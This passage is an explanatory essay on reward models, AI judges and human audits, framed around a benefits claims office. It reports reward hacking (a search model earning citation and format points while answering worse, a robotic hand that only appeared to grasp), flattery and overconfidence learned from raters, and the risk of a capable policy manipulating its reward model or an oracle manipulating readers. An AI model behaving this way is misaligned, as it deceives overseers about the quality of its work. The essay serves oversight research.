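If the policy has become twice as likely to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of 6. The raw weights vary too much to be practical for whole texts, so the researchers shrink them heavily. They then retrain the reward model after every 100,000 training samples.

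On a summarisation task with a small language model, the policy's win rate against the reference summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, was 62.9% with ordinary RLHF, 71.4% with one retraining of the reward model and 73.6% with two. But the researchers had also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so retraining the reward model seems to account for only about a third of the improvement.

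Retraining more often made the results worse, possibly because another part of the training system needs time to adjust to each new reward model. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) found a more serious failure when it updated a reward model continuously. With simple updates, the model's accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a reward model that never changed. Balancing the updates more carefully fixed this.

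Other recent methods differ in where they get the information for an update. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's current answers without new human labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) recalibrates its model in each training round using examples with human critiques. Updates without new human labels can make better use of what people have already said, but they have the same limit as the claims office's self-training. If the policy starts writing a kind of answer no rater has seen, the old comparisons don't show whether people would like it.

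### Asking people again

The direct solution is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers, train a new reward model, and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true gain rises by

β × d × log k

Going from one round to four adds about 1.4 × β × d, and going from four to 16 adds the same amount again. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Even if they do, new rounds don't remove the random-error loss shown in the best-of-100 example, because each new reward model has random errors of its own.

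Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model chose between them in place of people. After one round, true reward fell below its starting level once the policy had moved far enough. By the fourth round, it stayed above that level over the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

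Keeping the old comparisons and adding the new ones worked better than using only the latest. Policies did best when each round restarted from the original model. A policy that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. If developers wait until a policy is visibly going wrong before collecting new comparisons from people, they may have to discard the policy as well as the reward model.

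New comparisons can also reduce the total number of labels needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), compared a policy trained on comparisons collected in advance with policies trained on comparisons of their own latest answers. The best method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the system requested a comparison of the pair for which the predictions of 100 reward model variants differed most.

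This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of 200,000 collected in advance. The team projects that the advantage would grow to 1,000-fold with a million comparisons, but they have far less data than that. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse partway through training, and the team prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every reward signal.

The choices came from a simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same rater judged the final answers, so the experiment shows how quickly a policy can learn one rater's preferences, but can't show whether those preferences were good.

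### Long, confident and flattering answers

In the claims office, officers requested a doctor's report when they already had doubts, so a request predicted a refusal. Reward models pick up similar cues. Raters often choose the longer of two answers, perhaps because it tends to contain more information, and a reward model can learn to score answers by their length instead of their information.

Once the model is in use, requests for doctors' reports disappear when the officers stop working. Length remains as a cue, and the policy can keep making its answers longer as long as the reward model scores longer ones higher. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that longer answers accounted for much of the increase in reward during RLHF. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they still got most of the improvement from RLHF.

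Reward models also respond to how confident a statement sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) scored statements with a reward model and found an average of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for those with a phrase expressing certainty, and −1.86 for those with a phrase expressing doubt. The raters behind such models' training data disliked hedging, but they didn't favour phrases of certainty, which were slightly more common in the answers they rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). A policy trained on these scores learns to leave out expressions of doubt, including those a reader needs.

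*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models also prefer answers that end with a high confidence score. There is some evidence that this affects the finished chatbots. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared a model trained with RLHF to one trained on preference scores by another method, and found that the RLHF model sounded more assertive at the same level of quality. The paper calls this result preliminary because the two models also differed in other ways.

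Developers have tried to remove such cues one at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) built pairs of answers to bring out particular superficial features and measured how often reward models disagreed with people about them. Training the models on examples that penalised these features reduced the disagreement by 6.9 percentage points. But according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models usually rely on several such features at once, and correcting one redirects the policy towards the others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that leading reward models still preferred flattery and overconfidence, and that they were sensitive to the writing style of particular families of language models. A policy can therefore get a higher score just because its style is familiar to the reward model.

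New comparisons help with some of these cues but not others. If people like long answers only up to a point and the reward model hasn't learned that limit, raters who see the policy's bloated answers will reject them, and the next reward model can learn from those rejections. But if raters themselves prefer flattery, the reward model has predicted their preferences correctly, and new comparisons will reinforce the high scores it gives to flattering answers.

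### Rewards that a computer can check

For some tasks, developers can check answers against a fixed criterion instead of predicting human preferences. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. These checks don't depend on anyone's taste, and the known solution stays correct when the policy changes. But they cover only what the developers thought to measure.

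*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions by searching. It earned points for correct answers, and separate points for searching, for citations that looked well supported, and for using the right format. By step 1,000 of training, its reward had risen to about 0.50, while the share of new questions it answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length of its answers didn't help, because the model could still earn the other points without answering correctly.

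*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) found the same pattern in tasks that take many steps. Rewards for individual steps kept rising while the reward for the final outcome fell, and in one case the task completion rate dropped to zero after 75 training steps. With "gated" step rewards, the step and outcome rewards rose together.

Rewarding only the final answer can fail too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on a single maths problem for which a bare answer earned a high reward. Within 58 steps, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average response shrank from 511 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 46. Its accuracy also fell on several other sets of problems. This happened even though the checker had made no mistake about the answer, but training on one problem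 is an extreme case.

Checks can also help keep a reward model up to date. *RLAnything* (2026) trains the policy and the reward model together and uses the results of whole tasks to correct the reward model's judgments of single steps. This works only where a computer can check whether the task succeeded, which it can't do for most of what people ask a chatbot, such as how to word a letter of condolence.

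### Are fresh comparisons enough?

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the hopeful view, in which a person keeps giving feedback while the policy trains so that the reward model can learn about new behaviour as it appears. They assume that a model can learn what people want accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They acknowledge exceptions to the second assumption, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. Asking for an explanation can help, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. They also say that success isn't guaranteed.

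Later experiments support part of this view. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, each round brought the reward model closer to the rater it was meant to predict, and Asghari and colleagues needed a tenth of the labels. If a reward model's only problem is that it is out of date, regular new comparisons seem able to fix most of that with a reasonable number of labels.

The opposing view is that the raters contribute to the problem. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments ignore any gap between what raters choose and what people want. The other simulations ignore it too, because the simulated rater is right by definition. Gao and colleagues also warn that a more capable policy might deliberately manipulate its reward model, which the models they studied in 2022 were too weak to do.

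Which view is right depends largely on whether raters can see what is wrong with an answer. Most people can see that an answer is too long, but other faults are harder to see. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The raters approved of what they saw, and more comparisons of the same video would have trained the reward model to predict their approval more confidently.

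## What happens when AI judges replace the human labellers?

A reward model learns to predict human raters' choices from examples of those choices. Developers can also replace the raters with an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs. In the claims office, a second model would produce the labels used to train the first, and no officer would decide any claims. Human judgment would then have only an indirect influence, through the instructions people write for the judge, the text it learned from, and the tests they use to check it.

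### Feedback guided by written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels about harm with about ten written principles. They worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and wanted a chatbot that would turn down harmful requests and explain why. Their method had two stages:

1. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answers requests that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. It then criticises its answer using a principle picked at random, rewrites the answer, and repeats this several times. The developers train the model on the final versions.
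2. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, which the developers use to train the chatbot as in ordinary RLHF.

People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers who compared the chatbots preferred the one trained on AI feedback to those trained on human labels for harm. But the developers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while earlier raters had rewarded evasive ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a change in what the developers asked for.

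### A judge trained on deliberate mistakes

An AI judge can also learn from comparisons that a model has made up. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, did this at Meta, starting from the language model Llama 3 70B:

1. Take a question that a person once asked a chatbot. The team selected 20,582 that called for reasoning.
2. Have a language model write a good answer.
3. Have it alter the question slightly and answer the altered version well. This becomes the worse answer to the original question.
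4. Have the judge compare the two answers 15 times, writing out its reasoning. Keep one comparison that picked the intended winner, or discard the pair if none did.
5. Train the original Llama model on the comparisons kept, then repeat step 4 with the new judge.

For example, the original question might ask how long a 300-mile journey takes at 60 miles an hour, and the altered one might change the speed to 50. "Six hours" would be a well-written but wrong answer to the original question. The intended winner replaces the human label, although nobody checks that it is better. If it contained a mistake and the other answer happened to be right, the filter would keep only comparisons in which the judge chose the wrong answer.

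The team tested each round's judge on RewardBench, which compares a judge's choices with preferences held out from its training, and on human verdicts from another benchmark, MT-Bench.

| Judge | RewardBench score | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.4 | 77.8% |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 79.0% |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 78.7% |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 78.9% |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 77.5% |
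| Round 5 | 88.3 | 78.9% |

The same model trained on about 10,000 human-labelled examples scored 85.6 on RewardBench after one round and at most 87.0 after further rounds. So training on human labels gave better results at first, but training on synthetic comparisons did better later.

Agreement with people on MT-Bench hardly changed. GPT-4 reached only 79.1%, so disagreement among the human raters may limit how well any judge can do. Another possible reason is that the made-up pairs train a judge to detect when an answer misses the question, while people often choose between two answers that both address it. The team used no human verdicts in training, but it needed them in testing to see the difference between the two columns.

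### A model that marks its own marking

In self-rewarding training, a single model writes answers, scores them, and trains on its own preferences. If only its writing improves, it may learn to exploit flaws in its scoring, as policies do with an outdated reward model. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to improve the scoring too. Its model compared pairs of its own evaluations of the same answer, picked the one it judged more accurate, and trained on that choice.

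In each of four rounds, a small Llama model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer up to 11 times on a five-point scale. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without the extra training in judging. Another AI judge, GPT-4, decided the winners. The model had already had some training on human rankings, so people had helped teach it to judge.

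The model's judging soon became biased towards high scores. When it compared two of its evaluations, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices taught it to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from excellent ones. The researchers stopped training the model to judge after the second round. Its scores had matched human rankings more closely at first, but the improvement didn't last, probably because the model's answers had become unlike the ones people had ranked.

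Self-marking can work better when something outside the model corrects it. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reports on a small model that wrote and applied its own marking criteria. Training the criteria against verified successes and failures raised the model's average success rate from 72.3% to 74.8%. The rate was 73.1% when a much larger outside model wrote and applied the criteria instead. The differences are small, and the small model had verified outcomes to learn from, which a judge of condolence letters doesn't.

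Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested self-rewarding and six other methods that train a model to agree with itself. They applied these to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that faults that depend on how a request is worded tend to fade under such training, while stable faults get stronger. If so, consistent sycophancy would be hard to correct this way.

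### Judges that favour related models

Developers often use the same language model to produce training data and to judge a model trained on that data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can inflate the trained model's score. The judge's habits of style and format pass through the training data into the answers it later assesses. This differs from label leakage, in which the input gives away the verdict.

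Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge contests between the students. Their measure of bias compares two judges' verdicts on the same student:

bias = (win rate from the related judge − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

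Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above the 50% average, so the bias is 10/50, or 20%. Li and colleagues average this bias over the two students.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average bias |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
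| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini with one kind of student. The bias was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so using the same model in both roles doesn't always cause it. The bias also depends on how the student learns. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the large models only chose between answers instead of writing them, a setup closer to AI feedback.

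The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking them to abstain from judging those answers wouldn't help. A small program trained to tell the three students apart could do so 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a different style cut the bias between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human verdicts, changing the judge's instructions didn't help, but using a held-out set of examples to adjust its scores cut a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

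Later work found favouritism even without shared training data. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. The paper warns against measuring the bias by comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers, because the answers may differ in quality. Qwen judges supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than other families' answers, but Qwen's answers were also the best. Compared with other judges of the same answers, Qwen judges gave them only 7.6 points more support. All four families showed favouritism, from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and adjusting for human verdicts on quality didn't reduce it. Judges tended to prefer text they found easy to predict, which may explain much of the effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child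 safety, found modest leniency of the same kind among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

The simplest fix is to keep judges from scoring models related to them by family or training. *CoEval* (2026) never lets a judge score a model from its own family, and *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge for training and another for the final test. Neither method removes a preference that all model families share.

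### How often do AI judges agree with experts?

AI judges do best when experts have written down exactly what to look for. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys wrote a checklist for each of 413 legal questions. Three attorneys and three AI judges then marked 341 checklist items as passed or failed. The judges matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 86.5% to 87.4% of items, while two attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%.

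This doesn't show that the judges were better than attorneys, because a majority is easier to match than one person. Suppose each attorney is right on 91% of items and their mistakes are independent. Two attorneys will agree on about 84% of items. The majority of three is right on nearly 98%, so an equally accurate fourth attorney would match it on about 89%. By that standard the AI judges were slightly worse than another attorney, though still good enough for many uses.

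*SecRespond* (2026), which grades AI agents' responses to computer break-ins, found even higher agreement, with a correlation of 0.96 between AI judges and a security expert who used the same marking guide. The study used only one expert, so it can't show how much experts differ.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with people on both checkable and subjective questions. Five AI judges and three people rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

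| What they rated | Two AI judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Whether the answer made things up | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On the checkable question, AI judges agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. On the other two, their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level between people, although the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the judges have a common standard that people don't share. Averaging several judges' scores brought the result closer to that standard but not to the human one.

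Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare answers from four AI tools to questions in their own specialties. Three of the tools, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the same pairs. They generally agreed with the physicians on which tool was best but not on the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the physicians' and −1 the reverse, Gemini's rankings averaged 0.47, Claude's 0.27 and GPT-5.5's −0.20. Combining the three judges gave −0.07. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had rated lowest on every measure.

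With only four tools to rank, one swap changes these figures a lot. OpenEvidence, the company behind the winning tool, also ran the survey, and only about 1% of the physicians it emailed completed it. Another reason for caution is that in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on 50 answers to questions that left out important facts. GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once, and adding more judges didn't make the result more valid.

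### When people stop labelling

All of these studies needed people to give verdicts on the same cases as the judge. A developer who no longer collects human labels can't measure how often a judge agrees with people, and can only compare AI judges with each other. As with the claims model and the officers, two judges that make the same mistakes agree with each other, so comparing them won't reveal those mistakes.

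*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that three leading models agreed with each other on 84% to 91% of medical marking decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the majority of the three on 97%, but its own vote counted towards that majority. Agreement between models doesn't show that they agree with humans, and neither does a single judge's consistency when the test is repeated. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human raters' scores.

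Developers can still test an AI judge on old human labels, but like an outdated reward model, the judge could keep scoring 88 on its benchmark while rewarding a new kind of bad answer.

### The case for AI judges

Human raters aren't a perfect standard, and the attorneys disagreed with each other on about one checklist item in six. A strong AI judge can apply the same checklist to every answer without getting tired, the same advantage Goldberg's models had over his psychologists. But AI judges aren't automatically consistent. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the order of two answers changed the judge's choice in 55% of pairs. The judges were older open models, and a developer can detect this fault without human labels by running each comparison in both orders.

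The stronger argument is that people can revise written principles directly. When Anthropic's raters rewarded evasive answers, correcting this would have meant collecting new labels. With a written principle, the developers could change a sentence and have the judge relabel everything. Outsiders can also read ten principles, whereas nobody can take in tens of thousands of labels. In the claims office, a judge working from the written rules could apply parliament's new income limit as soon as somebody changed £20,000 to £22,000.

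Most of the allowance's rules are less exact than an income limit. If the rules say that a claimant must be "unable to work regularly", the judge has to decide whether that covers someone who manages three good days a week. Its answer will affect thousands of labels but won't appear in the text people can read. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that AI supervision could obscure how decisions are made, which is partly why they had the judge write out its reasoning.

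Somebody also has to notice when a principle needs revising. Parliament announces a new income limit, but there is no announcement when, for example, local employers switch to irregular shifts. An AI judge that reads only the forms will keep applying the old instructions, and the office won't know they need changing.

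## How many fresh human verdicts are needed?

The claims office can learn that its instructions are out of date if people keep deciding some of the new claims. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this with very little human time in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Adapted to the office, it works like this:

1. A claim arrives, and the model predicts what an officer would decide.
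2. The office acts on the prediction.
3. A computer picks a small share of claims at random for audit. Christiano's example is 0.001%.
4. An officer decides each of these claims from scratch, telephoning the claimant if necessary.
5. The office trains the model on the officer's verdict.

Christiano calls this counterfactual oversight because the model always predicts what an officer would say if the office asked her, which it rarely does.

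Nobody has to wait for the officer's answer, so she can spend an afternoon on a claim that used to get twenty minutes. The model then learns to predict her considered verdicts. Christiano suggests testing whether the model predicts the result of such a long review better than a person working at normal speed. If it does, he thinks the objection to letting the model decide becomes much weaker.

At a rate of 0.001%, an office with 10,000 claims a year would audit one claim every ten years. The rate suits systems that make far more decisions. A website that makes a billion moderation decisions a year would still get 10,000 human labels.

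### Why the draw has to be random

If the office audited only the claims that arrive on Mondays, a model could become accurate on those and stay poor on the rest, and the audits would never show it. If the computer instead draws claims at random, after the model has answered, any claim may become a training case. According to Arbital, if the model can't predict the draw, there can't be any noticeable difference between the cases it learns from and the cases it decides. Christiano doubts that this will often require a cryptographic random number generator.

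The draw deals with several of the office's earlier problems. If a factory closes and the share of complicated claims doubles, their share of the audits will roughly double too. The audits include wrongly granted claims, which never come back through appeals. And because the officer makes her phone calls after the model has given its answer, her notes can't leak into its input.

The guarantee covers average performance. A model that does well on the audited claims also does well on the others, within sampling error, but it may still be wrong about any particular claimant. The guarantee no longer holds if the audits stop, because next year's claims may be different.

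Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, lists four requirements in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*:

- **Supervised training:** the model learns by comparing its answer with a label, and earns nothing for what its answer brings about.
- **Independent labels:** the model's answer stays hidden until the label is on record. The officer may read the claim, but if she saw the answer, she might defer to it.
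- **Continued learning:** training never stops, so the model can adjust when cases change.
- **Random selection:** the model can't tell which cases will become training cases.

Dai regards this as the same device as the "counterfactual oracle" that Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke described in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to remove any incentive for it to manipulate the people who read its answers. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the hidden answer against what really happened. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it can gain only by correctly predicting what happens when nobody sees its prediction.

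They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 and the published prediction was 6, it earned 7.8. The correct published prediction for that company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

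Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong situation, because whoever asked has now read it. The objection holds for an investor, who needs to know the profit after publication, but not for the claims office, which wants to know what an officer would decide without having seen a prediction.

### What a hundred audits can show

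If the office audits 1% of its 10,000 claims, it gets 100 human verdicts a year. Count an error whenever the model and the officer disagree. For an error rate p and n audits, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 5% and n = 100, this is about 4 percentage points. An office that finds five errors in its 100 audits therefore knows only that the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. The range is lopsided because a rate can't fall below zero.

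That is too imprecise to detect the effect of the change in the income limit, which raised the model's errors from 500 a year to 800. The office would expect to find eight errors in 100 audits instead of five, but even if nothing had changed, it would find eight or more about one year in eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, it would need a little over 1,000 audits from before the change and the same number from after it.

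| Audits | Margin if the error rate is 5% | Highest plausible rate if the audits find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 points | 3% |
| 500 | ±1.9 points | 0.6% |
| 2,000 | ±1.0 points | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | ±0.25 points | 0.01% |

The last column uses the "rule of three". If the model errs at rate p, the chance that n audits are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean audits, an error rate above 3/n is implausible. To rule out a disaster that occurs in one claim in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 clean audits. Officers would have to decide every claim for three years, which would defeat the purpose of the model.

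Even a fairly safe model could fail this test. If it caused a disaster in one claim in 100,000, there would be about a 26% chance of finding at least one in 30,000 audits, in which case the office would have to start counting again.

The precision depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the number of claims. A thousand audits give about as precise an estimate for ten million claims as for 100,000. Small institutions therefore have to audit a much larger share of their cases than large ones to get the same precision.

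Officers make mistakes too, so some of the errors in the count will be theirs. A second officer can settle each disagreement. Mistakes that the model and the first officer share won't appear in the count.

### Auditing some claims more often

A random 1% sample would include only about three of the 300 people affected by the new income limit. An officer who reads those three files may see at once what is wrong, but three examples are very few to retrain a model on. The office can get more examples by auditing a larger share of the claims where it expects trouble, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the error rate.

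The correction is to weight each audited claim by one over its chance of being chosen. Take the office's 1,000 complicated claims and 9,000 routine ones, with error rates of 23% and 3%:

| Claims | Chance of audit | Audits | Errors found | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 complicated | 1 in 5 | 200 | 46 | 5 | 230 |
| 9,000 routine | 1 in 30 | 300 | 9 | 30 | 270 |

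Without weights, the office would report 55 errors in 500 audits, or 11%. With them, it estimates 500 errors in 10,000 claims, which is the true rate of 5%. The margin of error is about 1.8 points, hardly better than the 1.9 points from 500 audits spread evenly. The main benefit is that the office finds 55 errors to learn from, instead of the 25 or so that evenly spread audits would have found. It should use the same weights in retraining. Otherwise complicated claims, which are only 10% of real cases, will make up 40% of the training data.

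Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, make each case's chance of an audit proportional to the model's uncertainty about it. To estimate an average, such as the share of claims that officers would grant, they start from the model's predictions for all cases and correct them with the weighted labels. In their experiments, this method at best needed at least 80% fewer labels than classical methods.

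The method relies on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the office gives a claim only one chance in 1,000 of an audit because the model is very confident. If the draw picks that claim and the model is wrong, the error counts as 1,000 errors, and the estimated error rate jumps by ten percentage points. Giving a claim no chance of an audit is worse, because no weight can correct for its exclusion. A model trained on its own verdicts may be confident about almost everything.

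Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem in survey data on a presidential candidate's approval. They trained a model on little data, so its uncertainty scores were poor, and choosing people by those scores gave less precise estimates than choosing them at random. Their solution is to mix the two, for example:

chance of audit = (1 − ρ) × chance based on uncertainty + ρ × equal chance for everyone

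ρ runs from 0 to 1 and is set higher when the uncertainty scores look unreliable. With enough data and a good estimate of the model's errors, the mixture does at least as well as either method alone.

### Is there a minimum?

Christiano (2016) applied the idea to online discussions in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*. Under "virtual moderation", a trusted moderator judges a limited number of comments. A model learns to predict those judgments, mainly from how readers vote, and its predictions determine which comments the site shows. Readers supply most of the data, but the moderator's judgments determine how the model interprets their votes, so a reader who always upvotes insults would help the model recognise insults.

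Attackers could also exploit the votes. Someone could create ten accounts and have them vote in a fixed pattern on spam that the moderator is sure to hide. The model might learn to predict "hide" from this pattern, and the attacker could then use it against any comment he disliked.

Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, suggested combining Christiano's model with a similar scheme by Vitalik Buterin, in which people bet on what the moderators would decide. Each commenter would also stake a deposit on the moderators approving their comment, which would make spam expensive. The moderators would review the comments on which the model and the bettors disagreed most.

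In the replies, the commenter Dagon doubted that any such scheme could work without many more judgments by trusted people. Christiano answered that he saw no lower bound on the number. If a moderator charged a lot for each judgment, the site might need very few, because the prospect of a review would keep bettors careful. He accepted that some judgments are necessary to show bettors how the moderator thinks and to move money from bad predictors to good ones.

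They were partly arguing about different things. A model that has already learned a lot about people may need only a few of the moderator's judgments to predict the rest. In his earlier essay, Christiano gives the example of someone who says "Please be careful with those boxes". A listener can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them, without needing many examples of dropped boxes. But showing that the predictions are accurate takes a certain number of audits, however capable the model is. If the site wants evidence that the model errs on less than 1% of comments, it needs about 300 random checks without an error.

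### Choosing cases for a panel

Moderators also disagree with one another, so a single audit may record only the opinion of whoever was on duty. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that predicts how each member of a Reddit moderation team would vote on a comment and recommends a panel when disagreement is likely.

The researchers used 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people, and simulated the system on the 15% (about 16,000) set aside for testing. One rater decided each case at first. If the case went to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. The best rule was to call a panel when the first rater's decision differed from the majority the model predicted. Sending just over 30% of cases to a panel this way matched the five raters' majority nearly as often as sending every case. In a smaller test, where crowdworkers applied a real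 Reddit community's rule against rudeness, about 60% of cases had to go to a panel to come that close.

Calling a panel on comments where the model expected raters to be evenly split did little for consistency, because a second opinion on such a comment is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. These panels did reveal more disagreements than panels on randomly selected comments, which can help a team clarify its rules.

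The claims office can't copy the best rule, because it has no first human decision to compare with the model's prediction. It could still send a panel the claims it expects officers to disagree on, and use the results to rewrite unclear rules. Koshy and colleagues' system also lets moderators see the predictions before they vote. If the office wanted to train on its panel's verdicts, it would have to hide the predictions, because verdicts from people who had seen them wouldn't be independent in Dai's sense.

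### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In Christiano's scheme, the system acts before anyone checks. If the office wrongly refuses a claim, it can usually pay the arrears later, but it can't undo the harm if the claimant has lost her home in the meantime. Random audits would find few such cases, and only late.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a mentor before it acts. They multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because a single catastrophe makes the whole run a failure. If the risk is one in 10,000 per claim, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 30,000 claims is only about 5%.

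Their first result is that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their second result assumes that the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, and that an action that is safe in one case is probably safe in similar ones. The learner can then ask about unfamiliar cases and act alone on the rest. Over time, its rate of asking and its total risk beyond the mentor's both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to learners that also have to earn rewards.

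*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a different rule for when to ask. Its imitator keeps several plausible models of the person it copies. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose the probability that an officer would grant a claim is 90% under one model and 60% under another. The lowest probability of refusal is then 10%, so the imitator grants the claim 60% of the time, refuses it 10% of the time and asks her the other 30%.

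They prove that this limits the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the person had made all the decisions. In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to three demanding clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in only three eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of the real decisions.

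The proof assumes that the person's actual way of deciding is among the imitator's candidate models. The office might train five models on the same old files, and all five would confidently refuse a claimant who earns £21,000. Because the models agree, the system wouldn't request an officer's verdict. The office therefore needs random audits as well, and could require an officer's approval before any refusal that would be hard to reverse.

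### Keeping officers able to judge

An officer who audits one claim a month may forget how. Christiano replies that one person can oversee thousands of machines and so review several decisions every day. An office with 1,000 audits a year could give them all to the same four or five officers, who would each decide about one claim every working day. A country with fifty small offices could pool their audits.

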